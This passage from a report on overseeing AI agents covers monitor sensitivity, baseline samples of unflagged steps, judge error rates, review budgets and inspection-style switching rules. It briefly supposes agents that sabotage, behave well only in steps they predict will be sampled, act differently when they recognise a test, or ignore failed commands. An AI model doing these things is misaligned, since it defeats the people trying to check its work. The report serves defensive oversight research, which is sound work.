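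OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this offers little reassurance if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In that case, the comparison tests only whether the monitor catches the obvious cases.

GovAI's five recommendations don't include reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. That may be reasonable for deliberate sabotage. If people read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found no sabotage, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.12% of transcripts. At 50 million transcripts a week, that could still be nearly 60,000 transcripts with sabotage each week. Synthetic attacks are a better test for something so rare. Ordinary mistakes are far more common, so a random sample soon becomes informative about them.

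A company can also sample the flags that its filters discard. If people read 50 of the roughly 100,000 discarded each week and found one real problem, they would estimate that the filters discard about 2,000 real problems a week, with a 95% interval from about 50 to over 10,000. Even the lower end would double the number of cases worth a person's time.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a company could examine which flags reach reviewers, how quickly reviewers deal with them and what the filters remove. Thorough checks of this kind are expensive, and all such checks soon go out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They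 had planned two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

### Better flags, less reading

A monitor that ranks cases well can save a lot of human work, even if the agent is no better. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. People would review the low-confidence answers, and the rest would be accepted without review.

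If *c* is the share of cases that people review, *a* the share of correct answers among the cases they don't review, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = (1 − *c*)*a* + *ch*

Chatrath and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit for *R* was at least 76%. They assumed that *h* was 90% and did not measure it.

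| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without any review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to people, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among the cases not sent | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest *h* at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. The third row, calculated from the formula, shows the effect on the answers nobody reads.

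If people reviewed the same number of cases chosen at random, reliability would be about 80% for GPT-5.4 and 78% for Sonnet 5. Choosing cases by confidence instead therefore added about three percentage points for GPT-5.4 and eight for Sonnet 5. The rest of the improvement came from the reviewers' assumed 90% success rate.

That assumption may overstate how accurate reviewers are. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of silent defects, though on a different task. If reviewers got 75% of the cases right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. Poor reviewers also limit what any monitor can achieve, because *R* can never exceed *h* as long as reviewed cases are the most reliable ones, no matter how many cases people read.

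The percentages depend partly on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, and in the first half it met the target only when every case was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better, but it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, and its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A team choosing a monitor should therefore compare the review required at several targets, and prefer detailed scores to a few coarse labels.

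With GLM-5.2, people had to review the fewest cases (10.9%), and the estimated reliability was 76.2%. It did not qualify because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. When people review fewer cases, the result depends more on answers that nobody checks, so the evidence that those answers are good enough has to be stronger.

### A baseline sample of unflagged steps

READY's designers knew the correct answer to every case, so they could count the errors among the cases that people wouldn't review. A team auditing real work doesn't have those answers, and it can't rely on problems being flagged as they happen. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, only 31% had a deviation flagged by an agent, a tool or a checker during the run.

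The remedy is to examine some of the unflagged cases too, as TEMPER did. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and a monitor flags 200 of them. Reviewers read all 200 and find 60 faulty. They also read a baseline sample of 300 steps, drawn at random from the 9,800 unflagged ones, and find 3 faulty.

| | Steps | Steps read | Faults found | Estimated faults (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
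| Not flagged | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 98 (20 to 280) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 63 | 158 (80 to 340) |

Three faults in 300 sampled steps is a rate of 1%, which implies about 98 faults among all the unflagged steps. The monitor therefore flagged about 60 of 158 faults, a sensitivity of 38%. The interval around this estimate is wide because the sample contained only three faults. The sensitivity would be 75% if the monitor missed 20 faults and 18% if it missed 280.

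This monitor is very useful for finding faults, but it probably misses most of them. A flagged step is 30 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one, so reviewers looking for faults should read the flagged steps first. The 200 flagged steps contained 60 faults, while 200 steps chosen at random would have contained about three. But a team that counted only those 60 would conclude that 0.6% of all steps were faulty, when the best estimate is 1.6%.

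Even if a baseline sample of 300 steps contained no faults, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate, which again allows for 98 missed faults and a sensitivity of 38%. The team can narrow the interval by adding to the sample each week, as long as the agent and the monitor stay the same. With 12 faults in 1,200 unflagged steps, the estimate would still be 98 missed faults, but the interval would shrink to about 50 to 170.

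These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they miss the same share of faults in flagged and unflagged steps, the true number of faults is higher but the monitor's estimated sensitivity doesn't change. More likely, a flag makes reviewers look harder. If they recognise 80% of the faults in flagged steps and only 50% in the others, the true numbers of faults are about 75 and 196, and the monitor's sensitivity is 28%. The team can avoid this bias by mixing the two groups of steps and hiding the flags from the reviewers. TEMPER's monitors knew which sites were triggered and checked more consent forms there (a median of 44, compared with 35), but the committee that reviewed the grading of their findings did not know which sites were triggered.

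The baseline sample should also come from many runs, and the agent must not be able to predict which steps will be sampled, or it might behave well only in those steps.

The same readings can help set the monitor's threshold. If the 50 flagged steps with the lowest scores contain one fault, that 2% rate is hardly above the baseline, and reviewers could spend the time better elsewhere. If 50 steps just below the threshold contain five faults, the monitor should flag more. Extra flags take time to review, and a long queue also tires reviewers. After changing the threshold, the team needs a new baseline sample, because the old one came from a different set of unflagged steps.

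### Weighting each step by its chance of selection

The estimate of 98 missed faults uses a general method that also works when steps have many different chances of selection. Let *y* be 1 if a step is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and let *π* be its inclusion probability. The inverse-probability estimate of the total number of faults is the sum over all steps that reviewers read:

estimated faults = Σ *y*/*π*

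Each fault found counts for itself and for similar steps that nobody read. In the example, reviewers read every flagged step, so the chance of being read, *π*, is 1 and each of the 60 faults counts once. An unflagged step had a 300/9,800 chance of being read, so each of the 3 faults found there counts 32.7 times. The estimated total is 60 + 98 = 158 faults.

The method fails if some steps have no chance of selection, because nothing in the sample can represent them. Very small chances cause a milder problem by making the estimate unstable. If reviewers read one in a thousand of the steps that look safest, a single fault among them adds 1,000 to the estimate, and finding none adds nothing. The team also has to record each step's chance of selection when drawing the sample, since it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

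The simple version uses the monitor's scores only to divide the steps into groups. Ameur and colleagues use a version that also takes advantage of the scores within each group. Let *m* be the probability of a fault that a statistical model predicts for a step from its score. The estimate is then

estimated faults = Σ *m* over all steps + Σ (*y* − *m*)/*π* over the steps read

The first sum is the number of faults the model predicts. The second corrects that number using the difference between predicted and actual faults in the steps people read. Suppose the scores divide the 9,800 unflagged steps into 800 borderline steps with a predicted fault rate of 8% and 9,000 others with a predicted rate of 0.2%. The model then predicts 64 + 18 = 82 faults among the unflagged steps.

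A random sample of 300 unflagged steps should include about 24 borderline ones. Suppose that by chance it includes 30, and these contain all 3 faults that reviewers find. The model would predict 2.94 faults in this sample, so reviewers found 0.06 more than predicted. Multiplying that difference by 32.7 adds about 2 faults to the model's predicted total, bringing it to 84. The simple estimate of 98 was too high because the sample contained too many borderline steps, and the second formula corrects for this.

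The correction cancels the model's errors on average, so a bad monitor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This holds only if the prediction for a step doesn't depend on that step's own human label, so Ameur and colleagues divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model fitted to the others. The human labels also have to be right, because the formula treats them as the truth.

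### When the monitor's errors depend on the run

A team can measure a monitor's error rates once and use them to correct all later results, without a random sample, only if those rates stay the same. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded the work of web agents. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48% among the longest. A correction based on short runs would badly underestimate an agent that succeeds on long ones.

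They tested the consequences in a simulation with four agents and a judge whose errors depended on the kind of run. Correcting every agent's success rate with the judge's average error rates left the results off by as much as 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the simulation supplied those averages exactly. The corrected rates never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Using the formula above to combine the judge's verdicts with human labels for a random sample of each agent's runs kept the largest bias below 0.003.

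Another approach is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run. In a second simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs for measuring the judge's errors, the estimated success rate was off by 0.188 on average. With 4,800, it was still off by 0.077 because some kinds of run had too few labels. Labelling a random 12% of the runs under evaluation reduced the average error to about 0.02.

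Precision depends mainly on the *number* of labels, which the paper doesn't report, so the 12% isn't a share to copy. Human verdicts on 400 randomly chosen runs, without any judge, would estimate a 50% success rate with an average error of 2 percentage points. The paper's results also come from simulations, but the random sample's advantage doesn't depend on their details, because its labels come from the same runs the team wants to know about. The team therefore doesn't have to assume that the judge behaves as it did elsewhere.

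Adding more judges can't replace human labels if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. With three simulated judges and no human labels, the average error rose from 0.009 to 0.034 as the judges' mistakes became more alike. When humans audited a random 10% of runs, the average error stayed below 0.01.

Ameur and colleagues found that optimizing which runs people label did little to improve estimates of success rates. A uniform random sample had only 7.7% more variance than the best possible allocation. The gain can be much larger for rare faults that are concentrated in a few steps. In the example with 800 borderline steps, a reviewer who reads 105 of those and 195 of the other 9,000 gets about half the variance of a uniform sample of 300, or about the same variance as a uniform sample of 600. The estimate corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each fault found in a borderline step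 7.6 times and each fault found elsewhere 46 times.

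## A review plan for a fixed number of hours

Reviewers have limited time to check irreversible actions, flagged steps and random samples. The plan below divides one week of that time among the three. It is an example with invented numbers, and no team has tested it.

Every week, the team's agents make 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, or 200,000 steps. Its reviewers have 40 hours. At two minutes per step, they can read 1,200 steps, or 0.6% of the total.

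### Dividing the 40 hours

| What reviewers read | Step readings | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irreversible actions | 600 | 20 | Stop the costliest errors |
| The 200 other steps that the monitor scores highest | 200 | 6.7 | Find likely faults |
| Baseline sample, one step from each of 300 runs | 300 | 10 | Measure what the monitor misses |
| Two whole runs, drawn at random | 100 | 3.3 | Find patterns that no single step shows |

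The agent has to wait for approval before each irreversible action. That means about 120 approvals per working day, which several people should share so that nobody reads them all in one sitting. The team should define these actions by tool and type, such as every payment and every deletion without a backup, because reviewers asked to pick out whatever looks risky would be inconsistent. When Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

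The 600 irreversible actions are 0.3% of all steps. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, this team would have 1,600 a week, more than it could read with its whole budget, and would have to leave the less harmful ones unread.

Two minutes per baseline step is realistic only if the tasks are so similar that reviewers already know what the agent was supposed to do. If they needed ten extra minutes to understand each run, ten hours would cover only one step from each of 50 runs. Reading about ten steps from each of 20 runs would take the same time and be more informative, even though steps from the same run resemble each other.

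Each whole run gets 100 minutes, the time for 50 ordinary step readings. That is half a minute per step, enough to notice that the agent keeps repeating the same actions or never ran a test, but too little to check every result.

The plan includes no time for testing the reviewers. Every fourth week, the team could skip reading the two whole runs and have a second person reread 100 steps that the first reader passed.

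### What a clean week would show

The baseline sample represents the 199,200 steps that are neither irreversible nor flagged. If the reviewers find no faults all week, then by the rule of three, at most about 1% of these steps are faulty, at 95% confidence. That could still mean about 2,000 faulty steps, or an average of two per run. If the reviewers recognise only 70% of the faults they read, the limit rises to 1.4%, or about 2,800 steps.

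If reviewers found no faulty steps for four weeks in a row, the limit would fall to 0.25%, or about 500 faulty steps a week. This assumes that reviewers catch every faulty step they review and that the agent and its work don't change during those weeks.

Reviewers read every irreversible action, so the only uncertainty comes from faults they miss. With a sensitivity of 0.7, they would miss both faulty actions 9% of the time if there were two, and all three about 3% of the time if there were three. If they find no faults in a week, three or more faulty actions are therefore unlikely.

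If the steps flagged by the monitor usually contain faults, the team should worry when a review of them finds none. The monitor may have stopped working, or the agent may have started making a type of error that the monitor doesn't detect. Two clean runs show very little, since they are compatible with a fault pattern that affects three quarters of all runs. The team would need two clean runs a week for about 30 weeks to rule out, at 95% confidence, a pattern that affects 5% of runs.

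### Comparison with uniform sampling and with flags alone

To compare plans, suppose 3 of the 600 irreversible actions are wrong, and each wrong one would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary fault. Suppose also that the 200 flagged steps contain 60 faults and that 1% of the other steps are faulty. Reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the steps they read, early enough to prevent the harm.

The reviewers read 1,200 random steps under uniform sampling, and the 1,200 steps with the highest monitor scores under the flags-only plan. Assume the extra 1,000 flagged steps contain 100 faults, including one wrong irreversible action.

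| | Mixed plan | Uniform sampling | Flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 47 | 9 | 112 |
| Harm avoided (ordinary fault = 1) | 255 | 10 | 181 |
| Irreversible actions read | All 600 | About 4 | Only flagged ones |
| Evidence on the fault rate of ordinary steps | 300 random steps | About 1,200 random steps | None |

Reading only flagged steps finds more than twice as many faults as the mixed plan, but avoids less harm. The difference in harm depends on how well the monitor detects dangerous actions. If it flagged two of the three wrong irreversible actions, both plans would avoid about the same amount of harm, and if it flagged all three, the flags-only plan would avoid more. But a team using the flags-only plan could not tell which case it was in, because it would never read an unflagged step. Uniform sampling gives the best estimate of the fault rate, with an interval about half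 as wide as the baseline sample's, but prevents almost no harm.

Choosing by harm also worked better in a test with recorded agent runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 test runs of a customer-service agent on 70 airline tasks. They gave each task an impact score from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. With a limit of 50 test runs, their best method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% for uniform testing. This method learns from results and from features of each task, such as whether it involves a payment. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%.

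The gain for an auditor would probably be smaller. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury count every failure as a new discovery, so a method can score well by returning to the same broken task, even though a tenth example of the same fault teaches a team little. Their agent also failed in about four in ten runs, and faults that common are easy to find again. They warn that a task with few test runs hasn't been shown to be safe.

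*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much effort a review takes and whether the reviewer can act on the error. When people could review 20% of the cases in its test data, a ranking that included these factors left nearly the same exposure to wrong answers as a ranking by risk alone. It did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

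A complicated method of selecting the baseline sample has little benefit. In simulations for *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), a method that shifted human labels towards the questions where AI predictions were least reliable matched uniform allocation with 18 to 23% fewer labels. That reduction would save this team only about two hours a week, and a simple random sample is harder to get wrong.

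### Adjusting the amount of reading to the results

The first week's division is only a starting point. Trial organisers have the same problem when they decide how often to visit a hospital, and Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, propose a Bayesian method with four steps:

1. The organisers choose an indicator, such as the share of patients who leave the trial early, and define typical values for low, medium and high risk. They assign an action to each level: a visit is unnecessary, recommended if there is enough money, or required.
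2. They calculate the boundaries between levels that would lead to the fewest wrong classifications.
3. They compare each site's observed value with the boundaries.
4. They take the action that belongs to the site's level.

For an indicator that counts how many of *n* items have a problem, the boundary between a higher rate *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₂ is

boundary = [ln((1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *p*₁)) + ln(*w*₂/*w*₁)/*n*] / ln(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

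Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the probabilities that the organisers assign to the two levels before seeing the data. If they are equal, the term with *n* disappears. For rates of 30% and 10%, the boundary is then 18.6%, slightly below the midpoint of 20%. In simulations with 10 or 20 patients per site, using this boundary instead of the midpoint avoided 60 to 70 wrong classifications in 1,000.

Xie and colleagues applied the method to a colorectal cancer trial in which an average of 25% of patients left early. They set medium risk at 40% and high risk at 55%, which puts the boundary between them at 47.5%. For a site with ten patients, the boundary rises to 61% if the prior odds are 7 to 3 in favor of medium risk, and falls to 41% if they are 4 to 6, so more sites get a visit. They also treated unusually low rates of three known side effects as a warning, since a site may be failing to report them,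 and an agent that never reports a problem deserves the same suspicion.

The team in the example could set its levels at 1%, 2% and 4% faulty steps in the baseline sample. With equal prior probabilities, the boundaries for 300 steps are 4.3 and 8.7 faults:

| Faults found in 300 baseline steps | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Keep the normal plan |
| 5 to 8 | Read more if there is time |
| 9 or more | Read more in any case |

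One week's sample often leads to the wrong action. If the observed fault rate is really 1%, the team will find five or more faults in 18% of weeks. If it is 2%, the team will find four or fewer in 28% of weeks. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a single site with up to 25 patients. In most cases, one indicator classified the site correctly only 60 to 70% of the time. Combining several indicators helped if they were independent and their risk levels were well chosen.

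Xie and colleagues concede that the choice of risk levels is subjective. The formula also gives equal weight to a needless visit and a missed problem. A team that worries more about missed problems can give the higher fault rate a higher prior probability. With prior odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the 2% rate, three faults are enough for the team to leave the normal plan.

### Reading more after faults and less after clean periods

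Factories have long used rules that combine the results of several batches. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) explains that such rules protect the buyer if quality falls and let the inspector save money if quality stays good. An earlier edition (ISO, 1999) also listed data, records and administrative procedures among the things it could cover.

According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection becomes stricter when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five consecutive batches pass. A single failed batch ends reduced inspection. If five batches fail under stricter inspection, inspection stops, and in practice the buyer no longer accepts the goods based on a sample.

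The team could treat each week as a batch that fails if the baseline sample contains five or more faults. An agent with an observed fault rate of 2% would have a 98% chance of at least two failed weeks in five. At a fault rate of 1%, the chance would be 23%. The rule would therefore rarely miss the worse agent, but it would still cause some unnecessary reading. Waiting for five failed weeks before stopping the agent seems too slow, since the agent would make another 5,000 runs in the meantime.

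When review hours are fixed, the team can read more steps only by doing less of its other review work. If it halves the number of runs, it has 300 fewer irreversible actions to approve, which frees ten hours, enough to double the baseline sample to 600 steps. Running the agent less often is also sensible once it has started to fail.

Reducing review should require a longer record than increasing it. An older American version of the rules, summarised in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, required ten passing batches in a row before reduced inspection. After ten good weeks, the team could cut the baseline sample to 150 steps and save five hours, but a clean week would then only rule out fault rates above 2%. The team should never cut the sample to zero, because it would then have no results to show when sampling should resume. A good record on ordinary steps also doesn't justify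 skipping irreversible ones.

For less serious irreversible actions, such as routine messages to customers, the team could use a continuous sampling plan. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposed this for checking typed trial data. In the classic form, reviewers read every item until a set number in a row have no faults, then read a random fraction, and return to reading everything as soon as they find a fault.

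Suppose reviewers must see 50 good messages in a row before they switch to reading one in ten. If 1% of messages are faulty, they will read about 16% of all messages in the long run. If 5% are faulty, they will read about 59%. The amount of reading adjusts without a weekly decision, but a reviewer who overlooks faults will switch to one in ten too early.

### When the model, tools or tasks change

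A clean record applies only to the agent that produced it. ISO limits its rules to a continuing series of goods that one producer makes by one process, and requires separate sampling for each process. A new model, a rewritten instruction, an extra tool or a different kind of task can make an agent's work a new process in this sense, even if the agent keeps its name.

Suppose the team has read 3,000 baseline steps over ten weeks without finding a fault. It then switches to a new model that gets 3% of ordinary steps wrong, and finds nine faults in the next 300. If it pools all eleven weeks, it will estimate a reassuring fault rate of 0.27%, though the current rate is eleven times as high.

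The team should therefore record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with every run, and start a new count when one of them changes. Xie and colleagues similarly recommend judging a trial site by separate time periods after an intervention, because its earlier data may no longer describe it. After a change, the team should also return to the normal amount of reading, whatever amount earlier results had justified. It should set a new baseline when the monitor changes too.

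Task changes are easy to overlook because nobody has to install anything. If the customer-service department starts sending the agent disputed invoices as well as address changes, last month's logs will contain little about the harder work.

### Probe runs where the logs are thin

To learn about rare or new situations before the agent meets many of them, the team can create test runs, or probes. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, developed a way to choose probes that fill the gaps in existing logs. They compare how often the agent will be in each situation and take each action with how often the logs and probes together cover that combination. The mismatch is

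Ψ = Σ *d*²/*q*

where *d* is the share of the agent's future work that falls into a given combination, and *q* is that combination's share of the collected data. Ψ is 1 when the shares match, and becomes very large when the agent will often do something that the data hardly contain. For a given amount of data, the bound on the squared error of the performance estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

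In a simplified example, an agent will handle equal numbers of refunds and exchanges, but its 100 old runs contain 95 refunds and 5 exchanges. The mismatch is 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.3. Adding 50 probes split equally between the two tasks lowers it to 1.6. Using all 50 for exchanges lowers it to 1.1, which makes the error bound 31% lower than with the equal split.

The full method works in rounds:

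1. It estimates from the logs how the surroundings respond to each action.
2. It predicts which situations the new agent will reach.
3. It finds the probe behaviour that would reduce the mismatch most, considering only situations that a run can actually reach.
4. It carries out some of the probes, adds the results to the data and repeats the calculation. Li and colleagues used three rounds.
5. It estimates the agent's performance from all the data, giving more weight to combinations that the data contain too rarely.

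In a small maze, the new agent's true score was 3.0. With 100 old runs alone, the typical error was also about 3.0, so the estimate was worthless. Adding five random probes hardly helped. Five runs of the new agent reduced the error to 0.9, and five designed probes reduced it to 0.3. With 50 probes, running the new agent was almost as good as using designed probes.

Designed probes also had a clear advantage in a driving simulator with recorded traffic. With 1,000 logged drives and 50 probes, the typical error was 0.011 for designed probes and 0.023 for runs of the new driving policy. With 200 probes the errors were nearly equal, and in one setting with fewer logs, running the new policy did slightly better.

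These experiments used numerical scores and situations that a program could sort into a limited number of groups. A language model that edits files and writes emails is much harder to describe this way. The method also assumes that an action in a given situation has the same result whichever agent takes it. This assumption fails if the team sorts runs only into "refunds" and "exchanges", because a new model may handle refunds differently. With those categories, old refund runs can still help after a change of tasks, but not after a change of model.

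In practice, most teams can run the new agent on the kinds of task that are rare in the logs or would do the most harm, using a copy of the real system where deletions and payments have no effect. In the week of a change, the 200 minutes set aside for reviewing whole runs would cover 20 of these test runs at ten minutes each, if reviewers mainly check the final state. The team should keep the results out of the baseline estimate, because it chose the tasks deliberately and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

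### What to do with a finding

The mixed plan avoids only about 11% of the total harm in the example, mostly because nobody reads the ordinary steps that contain nearly 2,000 faults. Reviewers can reduce the remaining harm only if what they find helps people discover and prevent other faults.

A single fault in the baseline sample matters beyond its own harm, because it represents about 660 others among the unflagged steps. The 95% interval for that number is very wide, from about 17 to 3,700, so the team's next task is to find out how common the fault is.

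Factories and trial organisers sometimes respond to a bad sample by checking everything. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans* describes this approach, called rectification sampling. In its example, inspectors take 50 items from a batch of 2,000 and check the whole batch if more than two are faulty. Replacing every faulty item they find keeps the average share of faulty items after inspection below about 2.7%, however bad the incoming batches are. Inspectors have to check many more items when quality is poor, about 680 per batch on average if 4% of items are faulty.

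van den Bor, Oosterman and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Source Data Verification Using Statistical Acceptance Sampling*, simulated a similar rule for trial data. It reduced the share of wrong entries from 5.6% to 2.3% while monitors checked 40.5% of all entries. Less than half of that checking was for the samples, and the rest followed samples with too many errors. If monitors had checked a random 40.5% and corrected every error they saw, 3.3% of entries would still have been wrong. Concentrating the work where samples had failed therefore made a clear difference.

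An agent team can't reread everything, since 200,000 steps would take nearly 6,700 hours, but it can search its logs. Suppose a reviewer sees that the agent ignored a failed command and carried on. A program searches that week's logs and finds 900 steps in which a command failed and the agent carried on. Reviewers read 50 of these at random, which takes 100 minutes, and confirm 35 as faults. An estimated 630 of the 900 steps are therefore faults, with a 95% interval from about 500 to 730. The team can rerun the affected tasks or warn the people using the results. It should also add the search to its automated monitor.

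A shared record of faults makes it easier to notice when they have a common cause. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) has a language model write one report per run that scores the work, locates the failure, assigns it to a category and suggests a cause. Counting the failures in each category over many runs can show which kinds recur and whether a new version has made them more common. The method shortens long records to a fixed length before the model reads them, so evidence of some faults may be missing. Reviewers should check a few reports in each category before the team changes anything.

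The baseline sample is not sensitive enough to show whether a repair worked. Testing the agent on more tasks of the kind that failed is quicker. If the agent made the error in 30% of such tasks before the repair, and the repair changed nothing, it would have only a 4% chance of avoiding the error in nine attempts in a row. Each attempt should use a different task, since repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. The team can keep these tasks and run them again before every later change.

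### Why ADAMON's monitoring prevented so little

Finding faults doesn't by itself make them rarer. In ADAMON, neither extensive nor reduced monitoring had a visible preventive effect. Brosteanu and colleagues blame the high number of violations partly on the trial protocols. While writing instructions for the auditors, they found that some rules seemed needlessly complex and sometimes ambiguous, and that others were so specific that they clashed with the hospitals' normal practice. In 89 cases, mostly from a single trial, staff broke complicated rules about which other medicines a patient could take.

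The ADAMON investigators conclude that no monitoring strategy can make up for a badly designed trial. Violations were far more common in some trials than in others, while the type of monitoring made no marked difference within any of them, which fits this conclusion. But the trials also differed in their patients and treatments, and ADAMON didn't test whether simpler protocols would have led to fewer violations.

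An agent's instructions and permissions correspond to a trial's protocol. "Tidy up when you are finished" leaves the agent to guess which files the user still needs. "Delete only the temporary files that you created in this run" is clearer, and the team can enforce it by denying the agent permission to delete anything else. The team should also remove some rules entirely. Brosteanu and colleagues note that some violations broke the wording of a rule without harming its purpose, and reviewers who spend time on such violations have less time to catch serious errors, such as a wrong payment.

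Prevention may work better for agents than it did for hospitals. A monitor has to retrain staff at every site, and they may forget or leave, whereas a corrected instruction or permission applies to every later run at once. But reading an agent's log usually doesn't change how it behaves, so it will make the same error again unless the team changes the agent's instructions, tools, memory or model.

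Better logging makes faults easier to find and repair. For each step, the log should show whether the command succeeded, who received a message, and what a file contained before the agent changed it. Reviewers would then spend less time reconstructing what happened. If that cut the average reading time per step from two minutes to 90 seconds, the team could review 1,600 steps in the same 40 hours instead of 1,200, and could more than double its baseline sample.
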